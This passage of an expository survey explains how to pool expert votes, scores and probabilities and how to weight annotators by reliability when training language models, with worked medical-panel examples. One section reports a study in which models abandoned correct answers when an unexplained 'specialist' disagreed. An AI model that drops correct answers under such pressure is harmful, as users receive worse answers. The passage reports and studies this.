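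The reason models err together is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found more correlation among their stronger judges, but leading models from different companies correlated about as much (0.42) as three from Google (0.40). Using judges from several companies may therefore add less independence than a developer expects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge made errors on the same items. Overly literal reading or a reluctance to award top marks could explain this, but the data could not separate the possible causes.

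### Pooling votes and scores

When a question has a correct answer and the experts are roughly equally good, a majority vote is a sensible default. A quorum rule, which Wolf and colleagues also tested, can require more or fewer votes than a majority. For example, a developer might reject an answer as dangerous if two of five physicians object, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers.

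Scores can be pooled in several ways. Suppose five physicians score an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 6.4 and the median, the middle score, is 7. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, is about 7.3. The median and the trimmed mean both limit the effect of the 2, which helps if the physician who gave it misread the scale but hides her warning if she was the only one to notice a fatal drug interaction.

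The median can be less precise than the mean when nobody makes a gross mistake. For five independent experts with normally distributed errors, its variance is about 43% higher. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on the first thirty forecasts people made for each question in forecasting tournaments, and the median generally did better because outliers affected it less. A vetted panel of five may have fewer outliers, and then the mean makes better use of each score.

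### Pooling probabilities

An expert can also give a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is safe to follow. The linear pool is the ordinary mean of the experts' probabilities. The log-odds pool converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), then averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability.

If three experts say 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the linear pool gives 0.733. The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as taking the cube root of the product of the odds. The odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 9, and their product is 31.5. The cube root is 3.16, which converts back to a probability of 0.760. This is higher than the linear pool because the step from 0.7 to 0.9 is large on the odds scale.

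*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related.

| Rule for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.733 | Each expert assumes a different reading of the case, and only one reading is true |
| Log-odds pool | 0.760 | The experts draw on the same evidence and report it with some distortion |
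| Multiply the odds, starting from 50% | 0.969 | Each expert has separate evidence, and half of all answers are safe |
| Multiply the odds, starting from 77% | 0.738 | Each expert has separate evidence, and 77% of all answers are safe |

The last two rows differ because each expert's probability already includes the base rate, the share of all answers that are safe. Multiplying three reports counts the base rate three times, so the calculation has to divide out the extra two. In HealthBench, physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time. A report of 0.6 is below that base rate, so it is evidence that something is wrong with the answer, even though it is above one half.

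Some theorists reject the linear pool more broadly. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts does not behave like a forecast based on all the information behind them. *Support for geometric pooling* (2020) cites a related impossibility result for experts who start from the same initial probability (a common prior). These objections concern experts who have different evidence about the same case. They do not rule out averaging when the physicians disagree because the patient left something out and each physician has assumed a different situation.

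The log-odds pool has a practical weakness when a report is near zero. If the third expert said 0.001 instead of 0.9, the linear pool would fall to 0.43 and the log-odds pool to 0.13. A single report of exactly zero would force the log-odds pool to zero whatever the others said. But the log-odds pool is less affected than the linear pool when one expert is unsure and several others are confident. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts from language models, notes that if the other forecasts are near 0.95, one failed attempt in five lowers the linear pool by about nine percentage points and the log-odds pool by about four. The paper favours log-odds because it worked better in practice, and states that it has no formal proof.

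A developer who only checks whether the pooled probability is on the correct side of 50% may never notice the differences between pooling formulas. For two reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas that Tammet and colleagues consider give values from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them lead to the same decision at that threshold. But a reward depends on the value itself, so the choice of formula can still affect training.

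### When to push the average further

Pooled probabilities are often too cautious. Extremising corrects this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%:

adjusted p = pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

If a is above 1, the result moves towards 0 or 1. With a = 2, the linear pool's 0.733 becomes 0.883. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that this adjustment improved pooled human forecasts of international events, and explained why.

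The mean of several forecasters' probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, for two reasons. First, probabilities are bounded. If the right probability is 0.99, a forecaster's estimate can be too high by at most 0.01 but too low by much more, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle, though they don't affect the median in this way. Second, forecasters who know that they lack information sensibly hedge towards 50%, which affects the median too, but the group as a whole may have most of the information that each member lacks. If ten people each say 0.6 based on different evidence, someone who had all of it could justifiably be much more confident.

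The second argument fails when everyone has the same evidence. Ten physicians who say 0.6 after reading the same answer and the same guideline may know little more together than each knows alone. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because people were already overconfident. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) also found that the best pooled forecast is not always more extreme than the average.

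Forecasters can choose the extremising parameter a by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Extremising is hard to justify when a developer pools judgements of legal memoranda or research plans, because there is often no such record and the experts have all read the same text.

Extremising is even harder to justify for a share of votes. The 0.6 from a three-to-two vote need not be any physician's own estimate. Extremising with a = 2 would turn it into 0.69, and very large values of a would turn it into 1, the same as a majority vote. The adjustment would make the panel look more united without any new evidence.

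### When every criterion passes but the answer fails

Rubrics raise a different problem, because a panel can vote on each criterion or on the whole answer. For example, three experts might agree that an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe, and then judge one answer as follows.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | No |
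| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority approves each criterion and a majority rejects the answer. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes its main example from law, where three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The conflict is starker in another of the paper's examples, where a majority supports each of three premises but everyone rejects the conclusion.

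List and Pettit proved that no clever voting rule removes the problem completely. Their theorem sets three conditions:

- The rule must work for any combination of individually consistent opinions.
- It must treat all experts alike.
- It must decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of group judgements. A developer has to give up one of the conditions or accept that the judgements may be incomplete or inconsistent.

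The usual solution gives up the third condition. Experts vote on the criteria, and the overall verdict follows logically from those votes. In the example, the answer passes. If the experts instead vote only on the overall verdict, the answer fails, but the panel has no agreed explanation for rejecting it. The panel could also require a larger majority. List and Pettit cite a result that consistency is guaranteed if each judgement needs the support of more than (k − 1) ÷ k of the experts, where k is the number of questions. With two criteria and a verdict, at least four experts on a panel of five would have to agree. With ten criteria and a verdict, any panel of up to eleven would have to be unanimous, which would leave many questions undecided.

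Probability helps in choosing between the first two options. Suppose five independent experts each judge each of two criteria correctly 70% of the time, and errors on one criterion are unrelated to errors on the other.

| True state of the answer | Accepted after voting by criterion | Accepted after voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 13.6% | 6.6% |

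Voting by criterion accepts far more of the good answers than voting on whole answers, but it also accepts twice as many unsafe ones. Its advantage on good answers grows with the size of the panel. Each expert accepts a good answer overall only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so a very large panel voting on whole answers would reject almost every good one, while one voting by criterion would accept almost all of them.

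There is a case for pooling by criterion when the criteria cover everything that matters, but they often do not. An expert may reject an answer for a reason that is not in the rubric, such as a frightening tone, and only the overall verdict will reflect it. Collecting both an overall verdict and a judgement on each criterion shows the developer where the rubric has gaps.

Many rubrics avoid the dilemma by adding points. If accuracy and safety are worth one point each, the three experts give totals of 1, 1 and 2, and the mean is 4/3. Averaging each criterion first gives 2/3 + 2/3, which is also 4/3. Adding first or averaging first makes no difference as long as the score is a weighted sum and the pooling rule is a mean. The dilemma can return if the developer adds a pass mark, a majority vote or a rule that any unsafe answer scores zero.

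### Discussion, the Delphi method and adjudication

The rules so far combine judgements that experts made alone, but experts can also talk before they vote. In the headache case, a colleague could point out the word "today" to a physician who had missed it, or explain how often blood thinners cause bleeding in the head. Discussion would be less likely to settle how much weight to give a missed bleed.

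The encyclopedia describes discussion as an exchange of sources. Each expert gains information, but their judgements become more alike because they rest on the same information. In the variance formula, discussion may lower σ² while raising ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the mean of five experts has a variance of 0.44σ². If discussion raises ρ to 0.6, the variance becomes 0.68 times the new σ², so each expert's own error variance has to fall by more than 35% for discussion to reduce the variance of the mean. For five independent physicians who are each right 70% of the time, a discussion that ends in full agreement has to reach the right answer more than 83.7% of the time to beat a majority vote.

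Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to let experts exchange information with less social pressure. Experts first answer alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator pools the final answers, often by taking the median. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the rest, but a persuasive argument that is wrong can still mislead the panel.

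Some evidence suggests that discussion helps. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute their team's success in a forecasting tournament to five causes, including putting forecasters in teams and grouping the best ones in elite teams. But forecasters can look up different facts and share them. Physicians who have read the same two answers have less to tell one another, so they may gain less from discussion. The gains in the diagnostic studies came from combining independent judgements, without any discussion.

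Agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that the discussion made the judgements more accurate, because agreement scores such as kappa rise whether the experts converge on the right answer or on the same mistake. If each expert records a judgement before and after the discussion, the developer can see who changed their mind and, where the right answer later becomes known, whether the changes were improvements.

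Adjudication takes less expert time than a full discussion. Two experts judge each item separately, and a senior expert decides only the items on which they disagree. If the first two are independent and each is right 70% of the time, they are both right on 49% of items, both wrong on 9% and split on 42%. A senior expert who is right on 85% of the split items brings the share of correct final judgements to 84.7%. This is slightly better than a majority vote of five ordinary experts, and it takes an average of 2.4 readings per item instead of five.

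The weakness of this method is that the senior expert never sees the items that the first two experts both get wrong. If the first two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, these items rise from 9% to 15.3% of the total, and overall accuracy falls to 80.3%. Sending the senior expert a random sample of the items on which the first two agree would show how common such errors are.

Adjudication also gives one person a lot of influence. In the study of French court decisions, the third legal expert decided a third of the labels, using their own view of where fact ends and law begins. If a senior physician settled every dispute like the one over the headache, the policy would learn that physician's tolerance for risk.

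## Giving some experts more weight than others

In adjudication, one senior expert makes the decision. A developer can instead let all the experts vote but count some votes more than others. An expert's reliability weight is the number that sets how much her judgement counts.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose an answer is either dangerous or safe, both equally likely before anyone votes, and an expert is right with probability p. Her vote for "dangerous" is p ÷ (1 − p) times as probable if the answer really is dangerous as it is if the answer is safe. When experts err independently these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

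log-odds that the answer is dangerous = sum of log(p ÷ (1 − p)) over experts who say "dangerous" − the same sum over experts who say "safe"

The best weight for an expert's vote is therefore log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the log-odds that the expert is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
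|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

An expert who is only as accurate as a coin flip gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the opposite side. If all the experts are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority vote is the best rule, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also proves for panels of language models.

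If a physician who is right 90% of the time calls an answer dangerous and four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time call it safe, her weight of 2.20 exceeds their combined weight of 1.62, so the pooled verdict is "dangerous". The odds that she is right are 9 ÷ 1.5⁴, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance. A fifth colleague who called the answer safe would lower that chance to 54%, and a sixth would change the verdict to "safe".

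On this panel of five, the most accurate expert always decides the weighted vote, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simple majority. The other four still affect how confident the developer should be in her verdict. The chance that she is right is 64% if they all disagree with her and 98% if they all agree.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If 77% of all answers are safe, the odds on "dangerous" start at 0.30 to 1, and with the same five votes the chance that she is right is only 35%. If her four colleagues all rely on one guideline and always vote together, their votes count as one, and her chance of being right rises to 86%.

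### Test questions with known answers

In practice nobody knows p. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies weighting experts by how competent other people believe they are. A more direct approach is to give the experts questions whose answers the developer already knows.

Setting weights from a short test is risky. An expert who gets nine out of ten questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to almost 100%, so her proper weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 6. If she gets all ten right, the formula gives her infinite weight and she overrules any number of colleagues. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's score prevents this, and gives an expert with a perfect ten a weight of log(11), or about 2.4.

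The best-known method of this kind is Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use for uncertain quantities. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity. Some are calibration questions from the expert's field, whose true values the analyst knows. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine an expert's weight, one for calibration and one for information.

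With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below her 5th percentile, nine between that and her median, nine between her median and her 95th percentile, and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. Counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 score about 0.97. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, which score about 0.006. The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, usually with a cut-off below which she gets no weight. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

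Experts often do badly on these tests. In 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*). *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also by Colson and Cooke, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weights improved predictions by 58% over a plain average of the experts' medians. Giving equal weights to the experts' full distributions improved them by 29%, so about half the improvement was available without giving some experts more weight than others.

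The 32 wins out of 33 are weaker evidence than they look, because analysts used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to test them. Analysts can seldom test the weights on the quantities they care about, since they consult experts when no data exist. They can set the weights on some calibration questions and test them on the rest, but this leaves few questions for either purpose. Robert Clemen argued in 2008, from a small sample of studies, that performance weights did not reliably beat equal weights on questions not used to set the weights. Later work by Cooke and his colleagues favours performance weights, but they are the method's main developers and advocates.

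A developer could adapt the idea by mixing in answers with planted errors, or cases where the patient's eventual diagnosis is known. Such a test would show which physicians notice a dangerous drug interaction, but not whose view on unnecessary hospital visits deserves more weight.

### Weights from agreement alone

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate experts' reliability without knowing any of the correct answers. Their algorithm first estimates the correct answers from the experts' votes. It then uses those answers to estimate how each expert behaves, and uses what it finds to improve the answers. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

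In the following invented example, three physicians mark six answers as dangerous (D) or safe (S). For each answer, the share of "dangerous" votes is the first estimate of the probability that the answer is dangerous.

| Answer | Adams | Brook | Costa | First guess: dangerous | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | D | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | D | D | S | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | D | D | S | 67% | 83% |
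| 4 | S | S | D | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | S | S | S | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | D | S | S | 33% | 29% |

The first guesses add up to three dangerous answers and three safe ones. Adams said "dangerous" about answers 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose guesses add up to 8/3. Dividing by three gives an 8/9 chance that Adams calls a dangerous answer dangerous. The same calculation for safe answers gives a 4/9 chance that Adams calls a safe answer dangerous. The two chances are 7/9 and 2/9 for Brook, and 4/9 and 2/9 for Costa. Each pair defines that physician's confusion matrix, a table of how often an expert gives each verdict for each true state.

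The algorithm now updates its guess about each answer. For answer 2, the votes D, D, S have probability 8/9 × 7/9 × 5/9 = 280/729 if the answer is dangerous, and 4/9 × 2/9 × 7/9 = 56/729 if it is safe. The chance that it is dangerous is therefore 280 ÷ 336, or 83%.

Answers 2, 4 and 6 all had two-to-one votes, but the majority's chance of being right now depends on who disagreed. It rises to 83% or 90% when Costa is the lone dissenter, but only to 71% when Adams is. Re-estimating how each physician votes from the new guesses gives Costa a 34% chance of calling a dangerous answer "dangerous" and a 32% chance of calling a safe one "dangerous", so her vote now carries almost no information.

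Chhan and colleagues use a different calculation for the same purpose in Crowd-PrefRL. If experts err independently, the votes of two accurate experts vary together more strongly than those of two poor ones. The method assigns each expert a number so that the product of any two experts' numbers roughly matches how strongly their votes vary together. These numbers form the leading eigenvector of the votes' covariance matrix and serve as the experts' weights.

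One weighting method was tested on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users who judged the movements of simulated robots. The users' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weights beat a majority vote mainly when the users differed widely in accuracy. The method can also flag a group that consistently votes against the rest, which may be a minority with a different goal, but it assumes that more than half the crowd shares the same goal.

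### Reliability weights in language-model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene algorithm to language-model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They mostly combined their method, RGPO, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its variants, which train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

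In RGPO, each annotator compares two answers and votes for A, B, or a tie. RGPO estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, works out the most probable true label for each pair of answers, and drops the pairs it labels as ties. An annotator's reliability is their probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible true labels.

RGPO then decides how strongly to train on each remaining pair. Let P be the share of the total reliability held by the annotators who chose A, leaving out anyone who voted for a tie. Then

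H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight of the pair = ½ × [tanh((1 − H) ÷ λ) + 1]

H is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The constant λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. For an even split, 1 − H is 0 and tanh(0) is 0, so the weight is ½ for any λ. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, the weights are as follows.

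| Vote | 1 − H | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Huang and colleagues object that ordinary DPO treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Under their formula, the headache pair would still keep 58% of the weight of a unanimous pair, unless it had been classed as a tie in the first stage. Using 1 − H directly as the weight would give such pairs almost no weight, but this did worse in their tests. That result is hard to interpret because using 1 − H also shrinks the weights overall, so the policy learns less from the same data.

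The consensus weight also makes little use of the differences between annotators, because it counts them in proportion to their reliability. An annotator who picked among the three labels at random would have a reliability of 1/3 and still count almost half as much as one with a reliability of 0.7. The log-odds rule would give the random annotator a weight of zero.

RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three measures. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, a variant of DPO that was unstable on one of the datasets. Each score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which an automatic judge rated the trained model's answer above a reference model's, and no panel of specialists checked whether the answers had improved.

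Better knowledge of the annotators may not explain all of these gains. In MultiPref, whose 227 annotators include some domain experts, RGPO raised the share of pairs labelled as ties from 12% to 29%, so it also trained on a different selection of pairs. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record instead, and "annotator 1" was whoever came first in the list. Training improved there too, even though the estimated reliabilities may not describe any real person. In MultiPref, the annotators with the lowest estimates were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs.

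Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability while the policy trains (their method is not the RePO mentioned earlier). RE-PO calculates the probability w that a given vote is correct, using the annotator's estimated reliability η and the probability m that the policy itself currently assigns to that preference:

w = mη ÷ [mη + (1 − m)(1 − η)]

The log-odds of w equal the annotator's weight plus the policy's, so the model in training acts as an extra member of the panel. If a physician with a reliability of 80% prefers answer B, and the policy gives that preference a 10% chance of being right, w is 0.31. Standard DPO would pull the policy from 10% towards 100%, a gap of 0.90, while RE-PO pulls it towards 31%, a gap of 0.21. Each annotator's reliability is the average of w over all their votes, so disagreeing with the policy also lowers the physician's reliability.

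On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO with standard DPO, using win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Base model | Standard DPO | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |

A language model again acted as judge, and the gains remained with a different judge model. But RE-PO also gained up to 7.0 points on data without annotator identities, where it used a single reliability for all the votes. Much of its benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to doubtful votes rather than from telling annotators apart. The gain also depended on the initial reliability assumed. On Mistral-7B, it was 7.0 points with an initial value of 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with the other three values tested.

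Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because the model might then place high confidence in wrong labels. This is a particular worry for specialist work, because developers hire physicians for knowledge the model lacks, and RE-PO would discount the physicians' votes in the cases that depend on that knowledge.

### Counting votes backwards

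Some experts may be wrong so consistently that their votes are useful in reverse, for instance because they misread the scale and gave 1 to the best answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed TriTrust-PBRL for this. It adds a trust value α for each expert to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(expert prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

A positive α means the expert tends to prefer what the reward model scores highly. An α of zero means her votes are unrelated to the reward, and a negative α means she tends to prefer what the model gives low scores. The algorithm learns the reward model and all the trust values together.

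The predicted probability depends only on the product of the trust value and the reward gap. It is 88% if α is 1 and the gap is 2, and also if α is −1 and the gap is −2. Reversing every reward and every trust value at once therefore changes no prediction, so we cannot distinguish three honest experts and one saboteur from three saboteurs and one honest expert, however many votes we collect. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when the experts' comparisons overlap enough, and the largest trust value is fixed at a size of 1, this joint flip is the only ambiguity left, apart from a harmless constant that can be added to every reward. Training the policy on the flipped rewards would teach it to do what the honest experts dislike.

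TriTrust-PBRL starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, so its first update follows whichever direction most experts favour, and later updates reinforce it. It learned the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but never with one reliable expert and three adversaries. In larger simulations with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries, but did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in size.

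Weighting experts differently also worked well on simulated control tasks. When one of four simulated experts gave reversed feedback on a robot-arm task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, while the standard method it builds on hardly ever succeeded. These experiments used no human experts, and the policies were not language models.

A real expert with a negative trust value may simply disagree with the others. Suppose two of the five physicians on a panel consistently prefer answers that send the patient to hospital, and the other three prefer answers that do not. The algorithm could give the two physicians negative trust and count their votes as further support for the answers they rejected. Reversing a vote makes sense when an expert has misread the scale, so a developer should first ask the expert whether that happened.

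### Expertise that depends on the topic

Using a single weight per expert also means treating each expert as equally accurate on every topic. If a blood specialist is right 90% of the time about anticoagulants and 60% of the time about rashes, her weights should be 2.20 and 0.41. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, her average accuracy is 75%, which gives a weight of 1.10. That is too low for anticoagulants and too high for rashes.

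*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) was an early study of this, using four simulated teachers who each specialised in different situations. When the algorithm sent each question to the teacher with the most relevant expertise, a simulated walking robot earned an average reward of 890, compared with 259 when it picked teachers at random. On a simpler balancing task the averages were 756 and 396, but results varied so much between runs that the difference is less certain. The algorithm was told how expert each teacher was on every question, which a developer would have to estimate. That takes more data than estimating a single weight per expert, because splitting the judgements across ten topics leaves only a tenth as many for each weight. Hosseini and colleagues still list trust that varies with the situation as future work.

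### When the dissenter is right

Agreement-based weights reward conformity, which is the most serious objection to them. In the table of three physicians, Brook got the best estimates by voting with the majority on all six answers, and Costa got the worst by dissenting on three. Suppose Costa had read a new guideline that the others had missed and was right all three times. The algorithm would have raised the probability of three wrong verdicts and reduced the weight of the only physician who got those answers right.

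A good reply to this is available when errors are independent. Accurate experts then agree with the majority more often than inaccurate ones do, because the majority is usually right. The reply fails when experts share errors. In the previous section's example, a fifth of the items were traps, and each expert was right on 30% of the traps and 80% of the other items. We can see the problem by adding an expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds and comparing how often each type of expert agrees with the majority of three typical colleagues.

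| | Agreement on ordinary items | Agreement on traps | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert, 70% accurate | 73.8% | 61.4% | 71.3% |
| Expert who sees the traps, 90% accurate | 81.7% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The much better expert agrees with her colleagues slightly less often overall, so a method that weights experts by agreement would give her no extra weight. Her lower agreement on the traps, where the panel needs her most, offsets her higher agreement elsewhere.

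Known answers can correct this. Suppose the developer knows that, as Costa said, answer 2 in the physicians' table is safe and answer 4 is dangerous, and fixes those two values before running the same round. The estimated chance that answer 3 is dangerous then falls to 29%, whereas before it rose to 83%. Two such test questions are enough to reverse the verdict on a third answer, at least in a table this small. Test questions help most when they include the traps, but a developer may not know what those are. Another approach is to ask experts to predict how their colleagues will vote, then look for an answer that is more popular than they predicted.

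Known answers don't help when the dispute is about values. Dawid and Skene's algorithm assumes that each item has a true label. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption for preferences, though they describe that label as a statistical summary of the votes, not as the correct answer. If the headache panel had split the same way on every question of urgency, the algorithm would have rated the two more cautious physicians as having low reliability because they were in the minority.

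### How much weighting can gain

Weighting experts by accuracy changes the verdict only when they differ enough in accuracy for a minority to outweigh the majority. The following figures assume that experts make errors independently and that we know exactly how accurate each one is.

| Accuracy of the five experts | Majority vote | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, 68%, 70%, 72%, 74% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
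| 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 90% | 78.6% | 90.0% |

On the first panel, the best weights always give the same verdict as a majority vote, because the two best experts together can never outweigh the other three. On the second panel, weighting adds only 1.4 points of accuracy, even though the experts' accuracy ranges over 20 points. Weighting produces large gains only when one expert is much more accurate than the others, as on the third panel.

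Estimated weights will do worse than these. With 20 test questions, the estimated accuracy of an expert who is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is more than the spread in accuracy across the first panel. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 525 questions. When experts are similarly accurate, a developer may gain more by using that time to collect extra judgements and weighting them equally.

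In HealthBench, differences in how readily physicians accept answers account for only 2.4% of the variance, so there is little leniency to correct. The physicians may still differ in skill. Two physicians may accept the same share of answers while one of them accepts the wrong ones, and that difference would appear in the residual variance. Measuring skill would require cases with known answers.

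### Weighting by credentials

Job titles are a limited substitute for measured accuracy. A medical licence is good evidence that someone knows more about anticoagulants than a member of the public does, but weaker evidence about which of five licensed physicians is best. Most of the professionals in Cooke's studies failed the calibration test despite their credentials.

Language models also respond to expert titles, which matters when a grader reads expert opinions or when several graders discuss an answer. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, along with the evidence needed to answer them. After each answer, a second message said that another assistant disagreed, describing it either anonymously or as a specialist in the field. The message included no reasons for the disagreement, and no human expert was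 involved.

All five models in the main test became less accurate when the supposed specialist disagreed with them, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the disagreement itself rather than the expert label, which changed accuracy by between -5.2 and +2.4 points compared with anonymous disagreement. The label hurt GPT-4o-mini most. It abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did.

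The experiment's specialist was a poor source by design. It always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a specialist is right 10% of the time. Tang and Lin show that changing answers then helps only if the model changes its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones. In general, the ratio of these two rates must exceed a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy. The logarithm of these same odds gives the best weight for a vote.

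A better-controlled test attributed the same two-sentence argument to each source. The expert label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often, and four newer models 2.0 points more often on average. Statements about reliability also affected the models. Adding that the specialist "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers from 7.8% to 1.4%, while mentioning a good track record raised the rate for all five models tested. A developer who shows expert opinions to a grader could therefore replace the experts' titles with their measured accuracy on similar cases.

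## Training when experts want different things

Reliability weights help when some experts are more accurate than others, but they don't resolve disagreements about priorities. Two competent physicians can agree on every fact about the headache and still rank the answers differently, because one worries more about missed bleeds and the other about needless hospital visits.

Suppose a large panel of experts has two camps, and each expert could rate from 0 to 1 how good an answer's outcome would be.

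| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of experts | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of experts | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the panel | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If each expert votes for the answer she values more, A wins by 60 to 40. But the panel's mean value for B is almost twice its mean value for A, because the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority considers A worthless.

### What a single reward learns from the votes

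These votes split in the same proportions as the headache panel's, so a Bradley–Terry reward model again puts A's reward 0.41 above B's. Training can turn this small gap in reward into a strong preference for A. Under the standard objective, which penalises drift from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the policy follows the reward. A policy that starts equally likely to write either answer would write A 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow this way.

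Collecting more votes would not show whether A or B has the higher mean value. If the minority valued A at 0.45 and B at 0.5, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but the means would be 0.54 for A and 0.50 for B, so A would be better on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

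Experts could give scores instead, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on scores converges to the mean value. But this works only if a score of 0.6 means the same to every expert, and it gives the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences, which can be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the less demanding option of collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one. Under some assumptions, this reveals which types of people are in the population and what each type wants.

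### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call information "hidden context" if it affects people's feedback but is not available to the reward model, such as who the expert is, which criterion she had in mind, or whether her attention lapsed. In their invented example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

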